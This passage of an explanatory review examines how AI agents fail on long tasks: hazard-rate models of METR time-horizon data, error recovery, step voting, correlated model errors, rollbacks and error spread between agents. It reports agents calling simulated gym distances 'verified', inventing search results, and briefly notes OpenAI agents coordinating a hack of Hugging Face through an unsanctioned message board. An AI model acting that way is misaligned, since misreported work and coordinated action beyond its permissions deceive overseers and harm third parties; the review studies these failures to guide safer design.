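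Ord found that this curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents seldom recover from earlier mistakes. On this curve, as with steps, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. If horizons double every seven months, the rate METR had measured at the time, an agent would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%.

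In METR's data, people did better on long tasks than they would have if their risk of failure had stayed constant over time. They succeeded about half of the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a constant risk, their success rate would have halved every 1.5 hours, falling to about 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord gives this prediction as 6.25%, which understates the gap.

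Hamilton (2026) then fitted a *Weibull* curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The number s sets the time scale, and the *shape* κ determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant when κ = 1, falls when κ is below 1, and rises when κ is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out. At κ = 0.6, for example, the hazard drops by about 24% each time the elapsed time doubles.

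Hamilton found a shape parameter below 1 for every model. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had about 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but their shape parameters were no closer to that of people. He concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, rather than accumulating errors and getting worse.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted this result because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since a curve with two adjustable parameters always fits at least as well as a special case with one. He now expected agents to do better than his half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

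| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |
| METR's curve, slope 1 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 20% |

*Predictions for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.*

The data don't show which curve is right at high success rates. Hamilton's comparison favoured the Weibull curve for seven models and METR's for the other seven. Yet Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as METR's. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with scoring errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

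Fitted curves are unreliable at their extremes. With a shape parameter of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, the Weibull curve implies that people reach 99% success only on tasks that take less than a tenth of a second.

The differences in shape between models may also be mostly noise. METR tested how well various curves predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and the best was a version of its own curve with the same slope for every model. Noise might explain a result that puzzled Ord, which was that Claude Opus 4.5 had a short 80% horizon relative to its 50% horizon but an ordinary Weibull shape.

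### How a mixture of tasks can imitate a falling hazard

Hamilton's curve describes success across many different tasks, so its hazard can fall even if the hazard doesn't fall within any single task.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks. Half are hard, with a hazard of 0.10 at every step, and half are easy, with a hazard of 0.01. At the first step, the agent fails 50 hard tasks and 5 easy ones, so the pooled hazard is 0.055. After ten steps, about 174 hard tasks and 452 easy ones remain. The agent fails about 17 hard tasks and 5 easy ones at the eleventh step, so the pooled hazard has fallen to about 0.035. By the fifty-first step, almost all the remaining tasks are easy, and the pooled hazard is 0.011. The pooled hazard falls because the hard tasks tend to fail earlier, even though the agent never becomes more reliable during any task.

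METR's data are even less direct evidence of how the risk changes during a task, because METR doesn't record when agents go wrong. It compares success on short tasks with success on different, longer ones. Mixing easy and hard tasks misleads here too, because average success then falls more slowly than pⁿ even if the hazard is constant within each task. A hazard that fell during each task would have the same effect.

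Ord noted this problem in 2025, writing that mixed difficulty could hide a constant hazard within each task. He does not return to it in his 2026 post. METR's tracker suggests that tasks do differ in difficulty, even when they take people similar amounts of time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks.

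Errors in the human times distort the curve in the same direction. In its March note, METR estimates that 80% of single human timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Some tasks listed as long are therefore actually short, so agents succeed on them more often than the listed length suggests, while some listed as short are long, so agents fail them more often. Both errors make success appear to fall more slowly with length, which lowers the fitted Weibull shape.

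### What repeated runs can show

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out what the success curve can and can't reveal. In Zhao's model, every task has its own difficulty Z, and an agent completes a task of length t with probability

exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

The shape k describes the hazard within a task, whereas Hamilton's κ describes the curve for all tasks together. Zhao proves that if METR's curve has slope β, it could have come from tasks with any k of at least β. A larger k only requires difficulty to vary more from task to task. If the slope is 0.8, the hazard within tasks could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising steeply (k = 2). All three would produce exactly the same curve, so testing more tasks or measuring the curve better would not distinguish them. The same holds for a Weibull curve, so Hamilton's κ, which is below 1, shows only that k is at least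 κ.

Repeated runs of the same task add the missing information. If the runs are independent, two runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k). A single run of an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long has the same chance of success. With a constant hazard, doing a one-hour task twice is therefore as risky as doing a two-hour task once. If the hazard rises, the second hour of a task is riskier than the first, so two runs of a one-hour task are as risky as a single task of less than two hours (about 1.4 hours if k = 2). If the hazard falls, the equivalent task is longer than two hours.

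| Hazard within a task | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 50% | 43% |

*Success at the 50% horizon if METR's curve has a slope of 0.8.*

An analyst can plot both success rates against task length and measure the horizontal distance between the curves. If the hazard follows a Weibull form with shape parameter k, the distance is 1/k doublings of task length, so a value above 1 indicates a falling hazard and a value below 1 a rising one. Zhao shows that telling whether the hazard rises or falls doesn't require a Weibull form. If the average hazard up to any point never increases with length, the distance is always at least 1.

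### What METR's data show

Zhao applied this test to the individual runs behind two METR releases. The older, Time Horizon 1.0, has 170 tasks, 14 of which take people eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced it with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, including 31 of that length. People have been timed on only five of those 31. The releases share 155 tasks, so finding the same result in both is not independent confirmation.

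No model in either release had a 95% confidence interval for 1/k entirely above 1. The repeated runs therefore don't support the claim that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, though they don't rule it out.

The older release points more clearly to a rising hazard, since the intervals for all five of its strongest models lay entirely below 1. GPT-5's estimate was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. At that estimate, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk of failure as a single task of about 74 minutes.

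The newer release is less consistent. Nine of its ten strongest models had intervals below 1 when all tasks were included, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. In the older release, three of the five still did under the same restriction. Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the estimates also changed. Across all eligible models in the newer release, the median was 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for tasks with human timings and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times. These medians cover partly different models, but the median for all tasks is lower than the median for either kind of task, so mixing the two kinds may create some of the apparent rise.

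The test also assumes that runs of the same task are independent. If METR launches several runs together and a server problem spoils all of them, their outcomes match for a reason unrelated to the task, which makes the hazard appear to rise. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches. The five intervals in the older release stayed below 1, as did three of the five he could calculate in the newer one. This check can't remove the effect of a problem that affects every batch.

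The analysis also assumes that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. This is doubtful, because METR assembled its tasks from three collections that cover different lengths. Errors in the human times probably have the opposite effect. If they are random errors around the true times, they raise the estimate, so the true hazard would rise more than the analysis suggests.

The most important assumption is that a long task behaves like a short one continued, so that the first hour of an eight-hour task carries the same risks as a one-hour task of equal difficulty. Ord and Hamilton also need this assumption when they interpret a curve across tasks as a description of what happens during a single task. METR's data can't be used to test it, because each task appears at only one length. METR's choice of tasks gives some reason to doubt it. METR's typical long task resembles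 debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones, and METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task.

Without this assumption, k above 1 means only that tasks get harder for the agent faster than they get longer for people. A four-hour task might require an insight that one-hour tasks don't. The agent could then fail because it lacks that insight, even if its hazard stays constant while it works.

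The mathematical core of Zhao's argument takes only a few lines to check, but the data analysis is harder to judge. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, and the confidence intervals are not corrected for the many models and variants tested. The case against inferring a falling hazard from METR's curve is therefore much stronger than the case that the hazard rises.

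### Typical tasks and random tasks

Mixed difficulty also complicates the meaning of an 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model in which tasks that take humans the same time can differ in difficulty, which allows two definitions of the horizon. The *typical* 80% horizon is the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty. The *marginal* 80% horizon is the length at which it completes 80% of randomly chosen tasks.

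The marginal horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks of average difficulty, 98% of easy ones and 20% of hard ones. If all three kinds are equally common, it completes 66% of one-hour tasks. It would average 80% only on shorter tasks. At 50% success, the two definitions give the same horizon because, in Moss's model, easy tasks then raise the average as much as hard ones lower it.

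Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR's figure was 15 minutes. He argued that METR's figures were about ten times too high, because someone who delegates a task doesn't know in advance whether it is unusually hard.

In the discussion below the post, METR's researchers objected that their curve already reflects the hard tasks, because they fit it to results from all tasks of each length. Moss conceded that he had been wrong to call METR's horizon the typical one, but did not accept that it was the marginal one either. A statistician who works with METR reported that his own model, which also averages over difficulty, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

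METR's March note supports the objection. One method METR tried averages the results of tasks of similar length without assuming any overall curve, which is close to measuring the marginal horizon directly. For Claude Opus 4.6, the note's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes by this method, almost the same as with METR's usual curve, whereas a tenfold error would have produced an obvious gap. Moss's distinction is still useful because an agent that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks may fail nearly every time on some of them.

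### The same task at several lengths

To find out how the hazard changes within a task, researchers need to observe the same task at more than one length. Zhao suggests *nested* tasks, where each shorter version is the opening part of the longer one. For example, a programming project that takes a person four hours could have checkpoints at the points a person would reach after one and two hours. The agent would attempt each version many times from a fresh start.

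If the agent completes the one-hour version 80% of the time, a constant hazard would predict 64% for the two-hour version and 41% for the full project. A falling hazard of shape 0.6 would predict 71% and 60%, and a rising hazard of shape 1.5 would predict 53% and 17%. Projects could still differ in difficulty, but each would be compared with shorter versions of itself. A hundred runs would leave a margin of error of almost ten percentage points on the two-hour result, so the experiment would need many projects as well as many runs.

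Even this design can't distinguish an agent that becomes less reliable from a project whose second half is harder. Researchers could test this by starting the agent from a correct version of the first half. If it does much better than agents that completed the first half themselves without a visible mistake, something about having worked through the first half is causing the later failures. Inserting errors at checkpoints would show how often the agent notices and repairs them. Sinha and colleagues had this kind of control in their running-sum experiments, but on a much simpler task.

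## Noticing, outvoting and undoing errors

An agent can still finish its task correctly after a mistake if it notices the mistake and can undo it. The pⁿ rule leaves out this possibility, and including it greatly raises the predicted success rate on long tasks.

### A model with recovery

Like the self-correcting text described earlier, an agent goes off track with probability e at each step and, once off track, returns with probability r. An agent that starts on track is on track after n steps with probability

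P(on track) = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

If r is zero, the formula reduces to the pⁿ rule. Otherwise, the second term shrinks toward zero as n grows, and the probability levels off at r/(e + r).

| Recovery rate per step | After 10 steps | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the pⁿ rule) | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 5% | 92% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% | 94% | 91% | 91% |

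*Chance that an agent is on track, with an error rate of 1% per step.*

An agent with a 1% chance of recovering at each step takes an average of 100 steps to get back on track. Even so, half of such agents are on track after 1,000 steps, compared with almost none of those that cannot recover.

The model applies only if the final state is all that matters and the agent can undo every error. Suppose the recovery rate is 10%, but one error in twenty is permanent, such as a payment to the wrong person. The chance of being on track after 1,000 steps is then 58% instead of 91%, and after 10,000 steps it is about 1%. Permanent errors accumulate as all errors do under pⁿ, however good the agent is at repairing the others.

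### How often agents recover unaided

Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, measured recovery from errors in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two tests of tool use. In BFCL-v3, the model carries out a series of requests by calling functions, and in τ²-Bench, it serves simulated customers under company rules. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, marked every wrong step and judged whether a later step repaired it.

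| | BFCL-v3 | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79% | 96% |
| Steps that were wrong | 16% | 29% |
| Wrong steps repaired later | 19% | 17% |
| Runs with errors in which the agent repaired all of them | 18% | 3% |

In one of the repaired cases, the agent had to set a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 yuan in dollars. It set the limit to 20,000, noticed in its next round of reasoning that it had skipped the conversion, and changed the limit to 2,857.14. The repair was easy because the new limit replaced the old one.

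The 19% is the share of errors that the agent ever repaired, so it is not the model's per-step repair rate, r. If ten steps typically remain after an error, 19% corresponds to an r of about 2%.

Many of the unrepaired errors may have been harmless. Qwen3-8B passed 34% of the τ²-Bench tasks in Li and Cai's main tests, but only about 7% of the runs they examined were free of errors or fully repaired. If the two sets of runs are similar, most successful runs contained either an unrepaired error that never affected the result or something the judging model wrongly marked as an error.

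These rates describe a small model and are a poor guide to the strongest agents. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in multi-agent systems when they traced 95 failed runs to their origins. An agent, tool or checking program flagged a problem in 29 of the runs. Agents responded in 34, usually with a retry or a new plan, but no response fully removed the wrong information. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent soon got stuck again. Because all 95 runs failed, the sample leaves out runs in which recovery worked.

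### Feedback that agents ignore

A model that rereads its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake. Li and Cai cite a benchmark, ReflecTool-Bench, on which models were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognizing external errors. A tool's reply is often better evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's understanding.

Access to tools doesn't guarantee better results, though. Li and Cai also tested CRITIC, an established method in which a model uses tools to criticize and revise its work. It raised the overall score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 33.2 to 34.3 but lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 39.6 to 38.6.

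Agents often have the evidence they need to catch an error and don't use it. Wang and colleagues found that in 68 of the 95 failed runs, a message or observation contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on the contradiction in seven of those runs. In 41, it was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

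### Voting on every step

A system can guard against mistakes an agent doesn't notice by asking for each step several times and acting only on the answer that wins. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The player can use a third peg along the way, but must move one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

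The MAKER system makes separate calls to a language model for every move. Each prompt contains the strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. No call includes the earlier conversation, so the context doesn't grow or fill up with old mistakes.

MAKER collects answers until one of them leads every other by k votes. Suppose there are only two possible answers and each vote independently picks the right one with probability p. Take any sequence of votes in which the wrong answer wins. It contains some number m of right votes and m + k wrong ones, so its probability is pᵐ(1 − p)ᵐ⁺ᵏ. If every vote in it is reversed, the right answer wins, and the probability is pᵐ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ. The reversed sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely, whatever m is. Every wrong win pairs with a right win in this way, so the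 right answer is also (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely to win overall, and

P(wrong answer wins) = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

| Required lead k | Error rate per step | Chance of a flawless million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

*Lead-by-k voting when each vote is right 99% of the time.*

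The votes rarely disagree at this accuracy, so a step takes only slightly more than k votes on average. Raising k from 3 to 4 therefore takes about a third more votes and turns a probable failure into an almost certain success. For a fixed chance of overall success, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

For the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a separate reasoning stage. The model made roughly one mistake per thousand short answers. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a flawless solution, and MAKER solved the puzzle without an error.

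It also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers were usually a sign of confusion, and beyond about 700 tokens the error rate rose to around 10%. These answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them mattered because they tended to occur on the same steps, where several bad votes could outweigh the good ones.

### When the voters share a mistake

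The formula assumes that the votes err independently. Voting removes nearly all of a model's errors if the model has a 1% chance of slipping on any step, but none of them if its 1% error rate comes from always getting one particular kind of step wrong. As with a majority of three, voting increases errors wherever most votes are wrong. If p is 40%, a lead of 3 raises the error rate from 60% to 77%, and a lead of 10 raises it to 98%.

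MAKER came close to such a failure at move 10,241, which took 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg with the top disk last. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read one list from the wrong end, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk when the top disk was actually disk 2. It then moved disk 13 onto that peg. Two versions of this mistake received votes because the model wrote the resulting position in two different ways.

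In a preliminary test, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. But a weakness that affects only a few steps in a million would probably not appear in a sample of that size.

Different models also share mistakes, so using them as voters doesn't fully solve the problem. Engineers call the joint failure of supposedly independent parts a *common-cause failure*. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate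 models, even if they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer keys, since good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

Voting also depends on whether models fail on the same questions. One can summarize this with an effective number of voters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the actual number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the voters always err together. *Odds Law* (2026) notes that n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones.

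Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent errors. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. In about half of the errors shared by all nine models, they answered "contradiction" where most people did not, so part of the correlation may come from the models applying a broader definition of contradiction than people do.

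The strongest models share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time.

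Adding weaker models doesn't necessarily help, even though their errors are less correlated with those of the strongest models. A mixed panel of eleven models was equivalent to 3.8 independent voters, but its majority was right only 91.5% of the time because the weaker models made more mistakes.

*Odds Law* proves that a growing group of correlated voters still converges on the right answer if shared influences never push their accuracy on a question below one half. Correlation then only increases the number of votes needed. Adding voters doesn't help on questions that most voters get wrong, and such questions do occur. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

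All four sets of measurements concern separate questions, so they don't show how often agents would agree on a wrong action. But they suggest that voting works well against random slips and poorly against misconceptions, whichever models vote.

### Which tasks can be divided into steps

Step-level voting requires a task that someone knows how to divide into steps. Each step must come with all the information it needs, and the model must give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. The system must also recognize when two answers are the same. MAKER requires an exact match, which works for a disk move but not for a paragraph or a program, since two correct versions will rarely be identical. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide whether such answers are equivalent, but its mistakes would affect every vote. For programs, a system can run tests instead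 of comparing the text.

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle meets these conditions unusually well. Three short lists describe the whole position, and the prompt contains a rule that determines every move. A short program could solve the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. Their result therefore shows that a system of language models can follow known instructions for a million steps, but not that it can work out the instructions itself.

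The steps also have to be small. If a model gets 99% of single moves right, the paper's formulas imply that solving the whole puzzle with 100 moves per answer costs about twice as much as with one move per answer. With 1,000 moves per answer, it costs more than 10,000 times as much, because two long answers almost never match.

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers had the model work out how to divide multiplication problems. The system used voting to choose how to split each problem into smaller ones and, after solving those, how to combine the results. With enough votes, it solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Whether this extends to less structured work is an open question.

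The forty currency conversions in the invoice example would be easy to divide into separate steps, but voting on them would not reveal that the saved exchange rate is wrong, because every vote would be based on 1.88 and give the same incorrect total. Voting on separate steps does not reveal a bad plan either, and only helps the system carry it out exactly.

### Going back to a checkpoint

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a system's state, and a *rollback* returns the system to that state. Suppose an agent has a 1,000-step task and gets each step right 99% of the time. If it checks its work only at the end and starts over after every failure, it needs an average of 23 million steps to get a flawless run. If it checks after every ten steps and repeats only those ten when it finds an error, it needs about 1,100. Even if each check and save together take as much work as five steps, the total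 is only about 1,700.

This calculation assumes that the check finds every error, that the agent can undo everything it did since the checkpoint, and that a second attempt is independent of the first. All three assumptions are doubtful for agents.

A checkpoint is useful only if something else detects the error. Wang and colleagues judged that, even with perfect detection, returning the agent to its state just before the first fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, wrong information had already reached state the agent shared with others.

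The agent may also have acted on the outside world since the checkpoint. If it made a payment, it won't remember doing so after a rollback and may pay again. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching a unique key to each request so that the bank can recognize duplicates. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent writes its request afresh and may word it differently the second time, so a key computed from the original request may not match the new one. Keeping a record of completed payments outside the agent's restorable memory would avoid this problem. Permissions and confirmation prompts can also prevent some harmful actions.

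Li and Cai made rollback more useful by telling the agent what to change. They looked for points where several attempts at the same task diverged and led to different results, or where an agent looped. They then restored the simulated environment to that point, and a stronger model wrote a hint about what had gone wrong. The agent continued from there, and they trained it on the result with the hint removed.

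For Qwen3-8B, adding these restored runs to training raised the overall score from 43.2 to 45.4. Standard reinforcement learning reduced the number of errors but hardly changed the share that the agent repaired. Li and Cai's method raised that share by only another 2.5 percentage points. In tests with the 4-billion-parameter model, it also scored higher than standard training for the same number of generated tokens. These results measure the benefit of rollback during training, in environments that can be saved completely, so they don't show how much it would help a deployed agent, which can't, for example, restore a customer's inbox.

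### Measures that would have reached the error

Most of the failures needed more than a rollback, so Wang and colleagues also judged which other measures would have detected each error and could have acted on it.

| Measure | Would have reached the error | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 74% of runs | 11 runs |
| Goals and limits fixed before the task starts | 67% | 17 |
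| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 |
| Rule for stopping when progress stalls | 40% | 14 |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Tests with known answers | 21% | 8 |

*Selected measures judged against 95 failed runs.*

Source records were most often the direct remedy because about a quarter of the runs went wrong when an agent invented something, such as a search result it had never obtained. A rule against storing facts without a source would have rejected these inventions. An independent judge can catch the widest range of errors, but only if it reads the evidence that the agent ignored. A judge that sees only the agent's summary will often accept the same false claim, and the correlations between models suggest that a judge may make the agent's mistake even with all the evidence.

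These percentages are a language model's judgments about which measures would have helped. Nobody has rerun the same agents with those measures in place. The runs also come from question-answering and programming tasks in closed environments, and almost none of the runs changed anything outside them.

Some failures began outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and the run crashed. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Earlier annotators had blamed the agent in charge for four of these 25 failures and other agents for the remaining 21.

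### Errors that nobody was told about

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 failures of this hidden kind in a personal assistant that he runs on a single Mac. It carries out about 40 scheduled jobs using models from eight providers and sends him the results by chat. Wu documented the failures from 9 April to 2 June 2026. They had gone unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days while the automatic checks showed everything working.

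In one incident, a malformed character in web text caused a request to a language model to fail. The program wrote the error message into the file where the next job expected to find news. The model running that job read a series of messages about failed requests and wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The assistant sent this analysis to its owner in a routine digest. Wu calls this behaviour *fail-plausible*, because the system turns an error into a believable report instead of an alarm. The most important repair was to send diagnostic messages to a separate output, so that no model would process them as data.

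The 60-day failure concerned backups to an external disk. The operating system had denied the backup job access, and it did the same to the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal.

People found about 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's messages and noticing something odd. The system had 4,286 automated tests, but the study was unlikely to show them performing well because it included only failures that they had initially missed. It also excludes failures that no one has noticed yet. Wu classified the incidents with an AI system that had also helped build the assistant and write the paper. The percentages describe one closely watched system.

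Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents to see whether the daily audit could have prevented them. It could not have prevented any, but it might have given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought of checking for that type of problem. The checks he added afterwards would stop 13 of the 15 from happening again in the same way.

A check that never reports a problem may be broken. Wu found that 67 of the audit's checks had been running an empty line of code for months and passing every time. He discovered this when he deliberately broke something to test a new check and the check did not report it. He now tests every new check this way before relying on it.

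## How errors spread between agents

In Wu's assistant, one job output an error message and the next job treated it as news. The same kind of error can spread in a group of agents whenever one agent's output becomes another's input. Developers divide work among agents so that each can specialize or one can check another, but every handover can also pass on a mistake.

### Messages, memory, files and instructions

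Suppose five agents are preparing a bid to build weather stations. Agent A reads a supplier's price list and concludes that sensors cost $40 each, although $40 is the price of a box of ten.

Suppose agent A misreads a price from a price list while preparing a bid. If A sends the price to agent B in a message, B receives the number without the list and can judge only whether it sounds plausible. If A saves it in shared memory, other agents can retrieve it long after A has finished, perhaps for a different bid. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also lists repetition as a cause of spread. Three agents that copy the price from memory look like three sources, though all rely on A's misreading.

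An error in a shared file may not look like a claim. If A types 40 into a spreadsheet, the other agents may see only the totals, as with the saved exchange rate in the invoice example. If a coordinator uses the wrong price when it delegates a subtask, the error becomes part of the instruction. For example, if B is told to find a sensor for under $30, it may make no mistakes in its search and still be looking for something the group doesn't need.

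Omissions spread by the same routes and are harder to notice. If the coordinator forgets to mention that the stations must survive frost, B's instructions contain no false statement to question. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran groups of agents more than 29,000 times while dropping, delaying or altering messages between them. About 21% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with 76% when part of a message was missing.

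Shared media can also spread behavior between agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face over several days through an unsanctioned shared message board.

### One false price in three structures

How far the wrong price spreads depends on which agents communicate with each other. In a simple model, an agent accepts the price with a fixed probability each time another agent states it, then keeps it and passes it on.

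In a *chain*, each agent hands its work to the next, so agent A's wrong price gets no further than the first agent that rejects it. In a *star*, four workers communicate only with a coordinator. If A is a worker, the coordinator can protect the others by rejecting the price, but if A is the coordinator, all four workers receive it. In a *fully connected* group, every other agent receives the price directly from A. Agents that reject it receive it again in the next round, from A and from every agent that has accepted it.

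| Structure | 10% acceptance | 50% acceptance | 90% acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Star, error starts with a worker | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Star, error starts with the coordinator | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Fully connected, two rounds | 0.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

*Average number of the other four agents that accept the wrong price. In the chain and the star, each agent hears it at most once.*

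The table leaves out corrections, which travel over the same connections as errors. If agent D has the price list, it can correct everyone at once in a fully connected group. In the chain, D can protect only the agents after it, and B and C have already used the wrong price. In the star, D's correction reaches the other workers only if the coordinator forwards it.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, built a fuller model of this process and fitted it to experiments with planted false claims. In each round, an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ. An agent that doesn't hold it gets a separate chance β of adopting it from each holder it hears from. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i holds the claim, then

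sᵢ in the next round = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ)]

where the product runs over the agents j whose output reaches agent i. While few agents hold the claim, their number eventually changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ per round. The number ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections, measures how strongly the network feeds a claim back to agents that can spread it further. With five agents and two-way links, ρ is 2 for a star and 4 for a fully connected group. The claim spreads from a small start if βρ is greater than δ.

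| Structure tested | Chance β of passing on the claim | Chance δ of dropping it | Agents holding it at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized (star) | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Layered (chain) | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Decentralized (mesh) | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

*Values that Xie and colleagues fitted to their experiments.*

Individual links passed on the claim least often in the mesh, but the mesh had enough links to make up for this. In all the structures, agents hardly ever dropped a claim once they had adopted it. The fitted values come from particular workflows, so they may not hold for every chain or mesh.

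A pipeline can also be unsafe when ρ is below the threshold. In a one-way chain, no agent's output ever returns to it, so ρ is zero and the criterion predicts that the claim will fade. But a single pass through the chain can leave every agent holding the claim, which is close to what happened in the layered system.

### Faulty agents and faulty messages

Researchers can compare structures more directly by making one agent unreliable and measuring how much worse the group does. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They gave programming, mathematics, translation and text-evaluation tasks to six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote one agent's instructions so that it made mistakes that were hard to notice, or altered its messages directly.

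The faulty agent lowered performance by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones, where agents discuss the task as equals, and 23.7% in linear ones. Performance fell most in programming, by 22.6%, and least in translation, by 4.7%. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller loss in hierarchical systems to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the same work.

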